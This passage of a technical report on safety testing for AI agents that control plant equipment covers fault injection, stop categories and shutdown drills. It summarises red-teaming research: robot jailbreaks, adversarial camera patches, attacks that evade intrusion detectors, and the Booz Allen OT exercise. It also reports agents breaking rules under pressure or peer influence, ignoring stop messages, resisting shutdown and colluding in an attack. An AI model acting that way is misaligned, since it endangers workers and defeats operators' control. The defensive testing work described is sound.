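| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 4.2 | 1 | 2 |

The agents handled open errors well but missed about half of the silent ones. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents presented it as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave a more recent figure.

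Retrying fixed all of the weakest agent's open errors but did almost nothing for wrong data. Small changes in the table mean little, because the weakest agent's results without retries differed by up to three passes out of ten between the two experiments. Mazumder and Lia wrote the wrong-data scenarios themselves and call those findings a hypothesis. Results also depended on the model. Most of the agents used older or smaller models, and the one based on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 29 of the 40 wrong-data scenarios, compared with 13 for the weakest.

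A drifting thermometer is harder to detect than the outdated census figure, which came with a year that an attentive agent could check. The thermometer's readings have correct timestamps and plausible values, and reading it again gives the same wrong answer. An agent can detect the drift only by comparing the reading with something else, such as a second thermometer or the temperature expected from the heating power.

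### Faults in messages between agents

Some systems divide work among several agents. For example, one might read the sensors, another check the findings and a third decide what to do. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the messages between such agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, software and office tasks. In the main experiment they scheduled 16,200 faults, confirmed that 15,882 had taken effect, and left out the other 318.

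About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning the agents carried on as normal and the task failed later. The share depended on the fault. It was 76% when part of a message went missing but the rest stayed readable, and 26% when the message contained wrong information. No failures were silent when the final handover of results arrived too late or not at all, because the next agent could tell that something was missing.

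The arrangement of the agents affected success after a fault much more than the choice of model. In two arrangements, results reached the deciding agent by a single route, and about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. In another, the working agent also sent a copy of its results directly to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. In a matched comparison, switching to this arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for less than 5%.

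This advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because the copy branches off before the point where Zhou and colleagues inject the fault. It is like running a second cable from the same thermometer to the control room. The reading still arrives if one cable breaks, but both cables carry the same wrong value if the thermometer drifts. Protecting against drift requires a second thermometer, preferably of another type, so that the same cause is less likely to affect both.

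Agents could also recover from a lost observation if they received another one later. In one group of 110 runs with a lost observation, 82 received a later observation, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later observation failed. A control loop that reads its sensors every second has the same chance to recover from lost messages, but not from drift.

### Faults that nobody listed

Fault injection tests only the faults that someone thought to include. The interval of 86% to 99% for the 57 safe responses accounts only for sampling variation among faults like the 60 tested, so it does not apply to faults missing from the list. Tian and colleagues built their list from 107 reports of problems in 15 papers, which is more systematic than guesswork but leaves out anything those papers missed. A plant operator can add faults from maintenance records, alarm logs and past incidents.

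Language models can help turn safety requirements into fault injection tests. Abboush and colleagues gave several models written safety requirements for a car and had them choose which sensors to disturb. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 97.5% against the expected answers on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices. But it picked from a supplied list of five sensors, and an engineer still chose when each fault should start, so the result doesn't show that a model can think of a fault the engineers overlooked.

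Combinations of faults are another gap. EAST and AgentCheck injected one fault at a time, Alpha tried only one pair, and Abboush and colleagues limited their tests to two simultaneous faults, in line with ISO 26262. Twenty possible faults form 190 pairs. Testing each pair 60 times would take 11,400 runs, or about eight days on one computer at a minute per run. That many runs is practical in simulation but rarely on equipment, so engineers might reserve physical trials for pairs that could share a cause, such as two instruments on the same power supply.

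Most of the evidence on AI agents also comes from simulation or digital tasks. EAST and Alpha used simulated robots, and the studies of weights, tools and messages involved no physical process. The faults that engineers injected on a spacecraft, described in the case reports below, are a rare exception. The percentages from these studies therefore don't apply to a plant, but the procedure does. The warning about plausible but wrong data also applies, and two separate studies found this problem on very different tasks.

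Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a middle option. For the reactor, engineers could connect the agent, the real controller and the real interlock to a simulated process, then feed the controller a temperature signal that drifts by 0.1 °C an hour. The test would occupy the rig for two and a half days and show whether the agent noticed the drift and, if it didn't, whether the interlock cut the heating before the simulated reactor reached 90 °C.

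## Adversarial red-teaming

Unlike engineers who inject faults from a list drawn up beforehand, a red team looks for any combination of words, objects and timing that makes the agent do something dangerous, and changes its approach when an attempt fails. Its results therefore don't measure the agent's average failure rate.

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the agent causes a hazard in situation $x$, and $P(x)$ the share of normal operation spent in that situation. Ordinary testing estimates an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum:

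$$\text{normal use}=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x),\qquad \text{under attack}=\max_{x\in A} f(x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of situations the attacker can bring about. $P(x)$ doesn't appear in the second expression, so a situation's rarity is no protection, as with the one camera image in a billion. The maximum depends on $A$, which is larger for someone who can walk onto the factory floor than for someone who can only send text. Testers therefore have to decide which attacker they are imitating before they start.

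### Threat models

A threat model states who the attacker is, how they reach the agent and what they know about it. An agent that controls equipment has at least five channels to consider:

| Channel | Who could use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An operator, a contractor or someone with a stolen password | A request to park a robot in front of an emergency exit |
| Sensor data | Someone on the control network or near a camera | A printed pattern in the camera's view |
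| Objects in the scene | Anyone who enters the work area | A knife lying on the cup that a robot has to pick up |
| Other agents and documents | Anyone who writes text that the agent reads | A maintenance report with a command hidden in it |
| Work pressure | Managers and colleagues | Repeated messages about a missed deadline |

Some of these people mean no harm. A worker might leave the knife there by accident, and the manager may only want the order shipped. Reading a document can also compromise an agent. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* mentions a researcher who hijacked the programming agent Claude Code by asking it to summarise a page.

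Testers describe the attacker's knowledge on a scale from black-box to white-box. A black-box attacker sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. A white-box attacker can also see its internal workings, and a grey-box attacker can see some of them. A plant should probably include a white-box test, because employees and suppliers already have much of this knowledge, and documents can leak.

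### Defining success as a physical hazard

A red team testing an agent that controls equipment should count an attack as successful when the equipment enters a hazardous state, and should confirm this with an instrument that the attack can't affect. Chatbot tests usually look for harmful text instead, but an agent might write an offensive sentence without moving anything, or open the wrong valve while writing politely. Experiments by Yu and colleagues showed that an agent may even refuse a request in words and then carry it out.

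Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, a method for red-teaming robots, define hazards precisely enough for a program to detect. They write $\phi(s_t,a_t)=1$ if a specified event happens at time $t$, when the system is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and 0 otherwise. They then distinguish three types of hazard, which would look like this in a reactor:

- An immediate hazard needs only one event, such as the temperature rising above 90 °C.
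- A cumulative hazard occurs when the events add up to more than a limit, $\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)>\eta$. For example, a valve might wear out after too many movements in one shift.
- A conditional hazard depends on order, such as the heating coming on after the cooling pump has stopped.

A red team that checks only the temperature limit would miss the worn valve. It might also miss the heating if the run ended before the reactor exceeded that limit.

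### Jailbreaking a robot

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its safety training should prevent. In 2024, researchers introduced RoboPAIR, a program that generates such prompts for robots controlled by language models. They showed that jailbreaks could make even commercial robots behave dangerously, for example by colliding with people.

Some of the same researchers then developed a defence called RoboGuard. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested it on a robot whose plans came from GPT-4o, now an old model. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as knocking a shelf onto someone, and wrote ten requests for each. Testing each request in three simulated environments gave 210 trials per attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

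| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR against the guarded robot, black-box | – | 2.5% |
| Same, with access to the robot's map | – | 2.9% |
| Same, with access to the guard's constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

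A tester who used only plain requests would have concluded that the unguarded robot was fairly safe. The guard made every attack much less successful and didn't block any of the safe tasks. Attackers who knew more about the guard did somewhat better against it.

RoboGuard uses a second language model that isn't given the user's words. This model turns general rules, such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map into formal constraints, and a conventional program rejects any plan that violates them. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that this last step works, so the remaining failures came from constraints that the second model got wrong or left out. In some trials, for instance, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. An attacker who can falsify the robot's sensor data might keep a person off the map, but the experiments didn't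 include that attack.

On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the guard was absent and with none when it was on. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the guard's perfect result to scenes that were easier than those in simulation, but it could also be luck. If each attack had the 2.3% chance of success seen in simulation, 35 independent attacks would all fail about 44% of the time.

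### Misleading a robot through its camera

An attacker can disrupt a vision-language-action model without changing its instruction. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches that disrupt a robot's model when they appear in the camera's view. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or which arm it controls, so keeping the design secret offers little protection. The paper's defence is to retrain the part of the model that processes images so that it responds similarly with and without the patch.

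Researchers have since tried to cause more specific effects. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) concerns attacks that divert a robot to a different task, and cites earlier work on attacks that freeze its movements. A freeze counts as a successful attack only if stopping is unsafe, as it is for an arm holding a part in a furnace.

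RedVLA adds one ordinary object to a scene and adjusts its position, over at most ten rounds, until the robot does something unsafe. It doesn't change the instruction or the camera signal, and the task must remain possible to complete safely. Zhang and colleagues tested six models in simulation, with ten trials per scene. The attack's average success rate ranged from 64.9% for the weakest model, OpenVLA, to 95.5% for π0.5. Immediate hazards were easier to cause than cumulative or conditional ones. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot either finished its task or at least handled one of the right objects, so the attack wasn't simply making it malfunction.

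These rates don't predict how often a robot would grab a knife in an ordinary kitchen, because the program placed the objects where they would cause trouble. They also make weak robots look safer than they are. An improved version of OpenVLA completed 97.1% of its normal tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but the attack succeeded against it 90.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the original. One likely reason is that a less capable robot can fail before it does any harm, for example by never reaching the table. Testers should therefore report the robot's normal success rate next to the attack's.

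Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on real arms with two of the models and three pick-and-place tasks. The robots normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the team laid a knife on the target or stood cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. The team ran ten of these trials per task. The movement that knocked over a cup could also tip over a flask of solvent.

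They also built a guard that monitors the model's internal signals and stops the robot when it predicts an unsafe action. The guard reduced the attack's success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it also lowered normal task success by 10 points. An operator couldn't rely on this guard alone, because almost half of the attacks on unfamiliar tasks still worked.

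### Damage that an AI detector misses

Some plants use AI to watch for intruders, and attackers can target that AI too. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing system with a real Siemens PLC and industrial network equipment. They trained a reinforcement-learning attacker to time small disturbances that gradually wore out the actuators and spoiled the product, while evading the neural networks that monitored the system.

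The attack reduced recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, by 17% to 28% with a black-box attacker, by 29% to 69% with a grey-box attacker and by up to 99.95% with a white-box attacker. A plant that tested its detector only against black-box attackers, who have no inside knowledge, would have greatly overestimated its protection.

The study tested only detectors based on neural networks, not those that check whether measurements obey fixed physical relationships. The attack also suits batch processes best, because their normal variation can hide small delays. The attack still matters to an operator whose agent is supposed to hand over control when the detector raises an alarm, because without an alarm the agent would carry on. Counting valve movements separately from the detector could reveal this kind of wear.

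### Pressure to break the rules

An agent's coworkers can push it into dangerous behavior without attacking it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explicitly warned against using the harmful tool. The safe tool always returned an error, with an explanation that the agent hadn't caused the problem, so the agent could finish the task only by using the harmful one.

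The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. In some scenarios, the messages described a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources or plans to replace the agent. In others, they offered the agent more power or suggested that nobody was checking its actions. The agent had up to 12 turns after each message, and the test ended when it used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

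Across 12 models, the average share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% by the highest pressure level. At that level, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing only without pressure would have misranked some models. Under pressure, the rate rose from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 3.6% to 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

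When Sehwag and colleagues asked AI agents whether they could use a forbidden tool, the agents correctly said they could not in more than 99% of cases. Yet the agents used the tool at an average rate of 46.9%, which rose to 64.2% when it was given a harmless-sounding name but kept the same warning and description of its effects. An override function called "maintenance mode" could therefore be riskier than one called "disable interlock".

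Agents under pressure also had more turns to give in. Longer exposure could therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it, because the agents that broke the rule did so after only two or three messages on average.

PropensityBench covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. It doesn't test plant control, and the models it tested are now dated, so the percentages don't apply to a plant. But the design is easy to adapt. Testers could make a reactor agent's approved cooling command return errors while a simulated production manager demands that the batch finish on time, then check whether the agent tries to raise the temperature limit.

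*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested how agents doing applied-science work respond to pressure from ordinary business users. The agents mostly withstood open disagreement but gave way in every scorable test where a user asked them to skip validation. Of the 40 pressure tests planned, 31 took place and 24 could be scored. A plant's report should also state how many tests were planned, took place and could be scored, because a test that never applied the pressure doesn't show that the agent resisted it.

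### Booz Allen's test on industrial devices

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran a red-team exercise on real industrial equipment and published the results in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, supervisory software, a motor drive and a robot arm. AI models played the attacker and achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robot arm and moved it.

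InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes a test in which AI models worked on an isolated network toward objectives fixed in advance. The models had to stop for human approval before each exploit and before anything that could have a physical effect. This approval step lets a red team use real equipment without giving up control of it. A team testing a plant's own agent could use the same setup and have an engineer check that the area is clear before each movement.

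Some defences worked for a time. One controller initially refused a command to stop, and a local setting on a motor blocked a remote start in one run. Firewalls and separated networks also slowed the models, though the models often found ways around them. The most serious weakness for a plant with its own agent was a gateway in the supervisory software that had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. A model concluded that someone who controlled this gateway could send commands to the equipment while showing operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this and that the exercise didn't show a real operator being deceived. An agent connected through such a gateway could do the same, so operators would need at least one gauge that doesn't depend on the gateway.

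The exercise doesn't show how an AI agent behaves when it runs a plant, because the AI was the attacker. Booz Allen chose the equipment and objectives itself, did not name the two models it used, and described the findings as preliminary. Nobody has independently replicated them. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it launched a product for defending against AI attackers together with an earlier report on the threat, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The exercise is good evidence that such attacks are possible in one laboratory, but eight successes out of eight don't give a success rate for factories in general.

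### Attempts, effort and fixes

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100. An attacker with a few hours to keep trying could therefore have a better than even chance of defeating an agent that "resisted 99% of attacks" in testing.

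The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because attempts often succeed or fail for the same reason. Before any tuning, a single attempt with RedVLA's scenes succeeded against OpenVLA 38.7% of the time. If attempts had been independent, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded in 91% of scenes. The measured figure was 49.0%, so some scenes nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. Testers should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating the rates for 10 and 100 from the rate for one. They should also report results for each scenario, since an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it.

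The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the channel. Someone with a stolen password can send thousands of messages overnight, but someone who has to enter a guarded work area may get one chance. Operators can also limit attempts, for example by disconnecting the agent after five blocked commands. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would then have about a 5% chance overall. This helps only if the plant detects the failed attempts. An attacker could also trigger the disconnection on purpose, so the fallback has to be safe too.

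The report should also state the hours spent, the team's skills, its access to the system and the number of attempts. The 5.2% figure for the best-informed attacker against RoboGuard came from attacks that used only 15 language-model queries each. A determined attacker could make far more, so the figure is weak evidence of how the guard would hold up against a week of work.

When engineers fix a weakness, the red team should first repeat the attack that exposed it and then look for ways around the fix. Without the second step, a fix that blocks only the attack's exact wording could pass. AI can speed up this retesting, and a team that can rerun an attack in hours can test every fix. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to reproduce attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, which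 they estimated took three hours instead of several weeks. Both the time saved and the attacks' realism are Anthropic and the laboratory's own assessment.

The agent also needs retesting when it changes. The Next Web reports that in a separate Booz Allen study of AI attackers, one model refused a task that a closely related version of the model carried out. The company concluded that a refusal in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. A new prompt or tool can therefore invalidate an earlier red-team result, just as it resets a count of failure-free trials.

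### When a red team finds nothing

Critics of red-teaming object that finding no weakness proves little, since the team may not have been good enough. Statistics partly support this objection. If 300 independent attempts fail, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper confidence limit of 1% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. At that rate, a persistent attacker could still have good odds. The limit also applies only to attempts like the team's own, and a real attacker may know a technique that the team didn't try.

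The usual reply is that a failed search is informative if the searchers were likely to find a weakness that existed. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious weakness. If the team would find it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}\approx 17\%$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has a critical flaw. If a red team would find that flaw only 20% of the time, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. To judge how likely the team was to find a flaw, readers need to know its effort and skill as well as the result "no critical findings".

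Engineers can estimate the team's ability by planting known weaknesses, such as a missing limit on one pump, and counting how many the team finds. This can overstate the team's ability. In the Booz Allen study of AI attackers, nearly every model found a planted software flaw, but all nine frontier models tested on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large program scored zero, according to The Next Web. Missing planted weaknesses can expose a poor team, but finding them doesn't prove that a team is good. Weaknesses that earlier teams discovered in similar systems are probably a fairer test.

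Red-teaming can provide convincing evidence for a limited claim, for example that four specialists with full access to the design spent 200 hours and couldn't get the reactor above 90 °C. An operator can use that result to rule out casual misuse and attackers with fewer resources, but not a better-funded attacker or a technique invented later. If the possible harm is severe, the operator should also give the red team full control of the agent and see whether the team can still cause the hazard. This test doesn't depend on finding the right prompt, and it shows whether the interlock works even when an attacker controls the agent.

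## Demonstrating stops and fallbacks on real equipment

An interlock that works on paper and in simulation can still fail in the plant because someone wired it to the wrong valve or the valve has rusted since its last inspection. In a demonstration, engineers deliberately cause a failure on the installed equipment, measure the response and compare it with limits they wrote down beforehand. A witness from outside the agent's development team watches and can ask the engineers to repeat the failure at a less convenient time.

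The proof that a safety controller will take over in time relies on valve closing times, which can be confirmed only by measuring the actual valve. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) lists worn components, which a wiring diagram doesn't show, among the causes of failure in autonomous systems, along with environmental stress and inadequate models of the environment.

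Passing ten trials in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure is at most 26% per trial. But a single trial can reveal crossed wires or a missing spring, because these faults cause a failure every time.

The witness also needs records that the agent can't alter, such as readings from a separate level gauge and the controller's own log. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, distinguishes between an intervention that was shown to come too late and one that lacks evidence. It treats control as unverified in the second case and recommends reducing the AI's permissions until someone can show that control works. By that rule, a plant that loses the log of a stop test has to repeat the test.

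### From a virtual controller to the plant

Engineers usually add real equipment in stages, so that they find cheap mistakes before expensive ones.

| Stage | What is real | What it first makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual controller | The agent and the control program | Mixed-up units or signal names, missing fallback logic |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the controller, its network and the interlock's logic | Actual delays, incompatible protocols, the effect of a pulled cable or a power cut |
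| Limited trial on the plant | Also the sensors, valves, motors and operators | Wiring mistakes, sticking parts, real closing times and stopping distances |

A virtual controller is a program that imitates a PLC on an ordinary computer. It runs the plant's control logic against a simulated process and receives the same commands the agent would send to the real PLC. If the agent sends valve openings as percentages but the controller expects fractions, a command of 1, meaning 1%, opens the valve fully. Engineers can find this mistake in an afternoon and then repeat the test thousands of times overnight.

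In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator produces the electrical signals a gauge would produce and reads the outputs that would drive a valve. The PLC, the network and the interlock's logic are the ones the plant will use. CISA and its partners warn that AI can be hard to integrate with existing OT because communication protocols and data formats differ. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the first stage that fully exposes these differences. Engineers can also unplug cables and let the simulated tank overflow as often as they like.

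The first plant trials can use water instead of a chemical, with nobody near the machinery and a simple script sending commands in place of the agent. Such precautions can make the results look too good. For example, a robot arm that brakes within 10 cm at half speed needs about 40 cm at full speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The last runs therefore have to use the full speed, reach and load the operating envelope allows.

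For a tank, engineers can start with the level well below the rim and treat a mark half a metre above the starting level as the overflow. An interlock that acts at a fixed height won't respond at this lower mark, so they have to either lower its threshold for the test and restore it afterwards, or test the interlock separately.

Engineers should also apply what they learn on the plant to the earlier stages. If a valve takes 45 seconds to close and the simulator assumed 30, they need to repeat every earlier test that passed and depended on that valve, using the measured value.

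### The time budget

Suppose the water in a tank is 0.5 m below overflow and rising by 5 mm per second. The process safety time is

$$\frac{500\ \text{mm}}{5\ \text{mm/s}} = 100\ \text{s}$$

Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and closing the inlet all have to fit into those 100 seconds. If detection takes 20 seconds, the agent's decision 15 and the valve 30, the total is 65 seconds, and the design passes with 35 to spare. But if the agent calls a language model that doesn't respond, and the software waits 60 seconds before switching to the fallback, the total becomes $20+60+30=110$ seconds, and the design fails.

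The calculation assumes full flow until the valve has closed. If the flow fell evenly during those 30 seconds, the water would rise by only 475 mm and stay just below the rim. But many valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly shut, so engineers shouldn't rely on this smaller rise unless they have measured it.

Retries can use up the time budget without anyone noticing. Automatic retries helped the weakest agent in Mazumder and Lia's experiments recover from failed tool calls, but three attempts of 20 seconds each take as long as one 60-second timeout. If the engineers want 20 seconds in reserve, the agent controlling the tank has 30 seconds to decide, including all retries. The PLC should run the 30-second timer, because the agent's software may have stopped.

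Averages hide this problem. If 49 decisions out of 50 take 15 seconds and the other takes 60, the average is 15.9 seconds and the average total is 65.9 seconds, comfortably within budget. The tank would still exceed its budget in one emergency out of 50. Eurasia Review makes the same point about measuring how long it takes to revoke an AI's authority, and recommends reporting the conditions of each measurement, such as the workload and configuration.

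The article also includes the time needed to confirm that the intervention worked. If the engineers wait until second 65 to check whether the valve has closed, and the check takes 5 seconds, a backup valve that also needs 30 seconds would finish at second 100, exactly at the limit. A sensor that detects within 5 seconds of the command whether the first valve has started moving would let the backup valve start at second 40 and finish at second 70.

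An operator can also take the decision away from the agent by using a level switch that closes the inlet directly. In this example, the switch needs 50 seconds, however long the model takes.

### Tests and pass criteria

The following tests use the same tank, with the inlet open and the water rising at 5 mm per second. Keeping the 20-second reserve means shutting the inlet within 80 seconds of the fault, which limits the rise to 400 mm.

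| Test | What the engineers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Unplug the link between agent and controller | The controller raises an alarm and shuts the inlet within 80 seconds |
| Frozen or late output | Make the agent repeat its last command, then separately delay its answer by 60 seconds | The inlet shuts within 80 seconds, and the controller discards the late answer |
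| Stale sensor | Freeze the main gauge's signal while the water rises | The inlet shuts within 80 seconds, and a separate gauge confirms the rise was no more than 400 mm |
| Out-of-range command | Send an opening outside the operating envelope | The controller rejects and logs the command, and the valve doesn't move |
| Power loss | Cut power to the agent, the controller and the valve, one at a time | The inlet shuts within 80 seconds each time and stays shut when power returns |
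| Operator takeover | Raise an alarm without warning the operator | The operator shuts the inlet within 80 seconds, and later commands from the agent have no effect |
| Restart | Restart the agent after each test | Nothing moves until a person resets the system, and no old command takes effect |

Many systems detect a frozen agent when its software stops sending heartbeats, short messages that normally go out every second or so. But this software may keep sending heartbeats while the model is stuck, so the test has to freeze the model and leave the software running. Turning off the whole computer would test only the easier case, in which the heartbeats stop too.

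A late answer is dangerous because it may have been correct when the agent began working on it but be wrong by the time it arrives. If an instruction to open the inlet arrives a minute after the fallback has closed it, the tank could start filling again. The controller can use time stamps to reject such commands if the clocks agree.

Restarting needs its own pass criterion because, as Eurasia Review points out, restarting a process doesn't show that anyone understands it or has contained it. The person who resets the system should first know what went wrong.

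### Three kinds of stop

For machines, the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Drive power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the drives goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

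Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same categories for the US standard NFPA 79.

The safest stop category depends on the machine. In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, which is safer if a person or a furnace door is just beside it. Machines without strong brakes may keep turning after a category 0 stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while an axis coasts down. The demonstration therefore has to continue until all movement has ended. It should also include a loaded gripper, since some grippers drop their load when they lose power.

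The European edition of the standard, as quoted in JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Which one depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The stop must also override every other function in every operating mode. Category 2 is unsuitable for dangerous situations, and wenglor's *Stop Category* restricts it to changes of operating mode. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so another command from an AI agent could move the arm unless something else blocks it. It might still appeal to someone running an agent because work can resume quickly.

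A normal test of a category 1 stop doesn't show what happens if the controlled braking fails. In this kind of stop, the ABB robot controller described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* uses the motors to brake and removes their power after about one second. If the braking failed and an arm kept moving at 1 m/s, it would travel about a metre before the power went off. Schneider Electric describes the controlled braking in a category 1 stop as not safety-relevant, so engineers should also measure how far the machine travels without that braking.

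The categories don't apply directly to a tank. A valve with a strong enough spring can close when it loses power, but many motor-driven valves stay where they are, so cutting power to one that is open would leave the tank filling. The power-loss test therefore includes the valve as well as the computers.

### A standard for fail-safe design

The stop categories cover how a machine stops, while a broader standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), IEEE 7009-2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, intended for developers, users and regulators. The project began in 2017, and IEEE published the standard in July 2024. Wallace, who chairs the standard's working group, writes in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence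 Base* that it sets out a framework of requirements and is free to download.

Wallace wrote the paper to accompany a public list of 505 sources on the subjects of the standard and a planned extension. Most come from a literature collection first built to inform decisions in industry. Only 70 of the 505 (14%) are individual empirical studies, while 365 are systematic syntheses of other research. The working group used earlier versions of the list while developing the standard, but Wallace cautions that the list isn't a product of IEEE or the working group, and that a listed source didn't necessarily influence the standard.

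StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes IEEE 7009 as including procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE's abstract of the published standard doesn't mention a scale. A buyer who receives a claim of "strong" fail-safe performance under IEEE 7009 should therefore ask which clause and which measurements support it.

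The same working group is writing an extension, P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which IEEE authorised in November 2024. It covers interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously, which is closer to the problem of having to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

In February 2026, an AI assistant called OpenClaw started deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she repeatedly messaged it to stop. According to the America First Policy Institute, she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

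A stop message can fail because it relies on the same software that is causing the trouble. The agent may have crashed or been taken over by an attacker, or it may not read new messages until it has finished a long series of actions. AInauten's *Australien warnt vor AI-Modellen, die Entwicklerabsichten umgehen* also mentions that agents in some simulated tests have acted to avoid being shut down.

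A dependable stop acts on something the agent cannot control, such as the power to a motor or whether the PLC accepts the agent's commands. A stop button on a screen may not be dependable, because its signal can pass through the same network and supervisory software the agent uses.

Engineers can test the stop button by replacing the agent with a script that sends "open the inlet" ten times a second while someone presses the button. The valve has to close and stay closed. The script should also try to reset the stop using every permission the agent has. An agent that stops sending commands when it detects the alarm would pass a weaker test even if the stop button were disconnected.

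### The stand-down drill

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in November 2026, proposes requiring a "stand-down drill" before an agent is given any access. The organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to all systems and ceased all activity. The article argues that an agent's agreement to stop means little if the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, still lets the agent use them.

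The drill has to include agents working together. The article's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Even so, testing each agent alone would have missed what they did together.

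Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one, even if the agents don't cooperate. If revoking one agent's access works 99% of the time and failures are independent, revoking access for all the agents in a group of ten works about 90% of the time. For 700 agents, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000. A plant can avoid these compounding failures by sending all the agents' commands through one gateway that the operator can switch off. The drill then has to confirm that no agent has another route to the equipment.

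Agents can also hand work to other software. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a logistics system and the main screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A drill on the tank should therefore start while one agent has a valve movement queued and another has just handed off a task. Engineers can then try a harmless command with each agent's credentials, check the queues and watch the controller's log for further commands. They should take the credentials to test from that log, because a list of known agents would omit any unknown ones.

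An experiment by the security company Check Point suggests another variation. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes an agent whose report required a file from a forbidden folder. The agent could obey the rule by reporting that it was blocked. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent broke the rule in 9% to 17% of runs instead of 33%. But in the main experiment, the rate rose from 44% when no teammate reversed its position to 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason.

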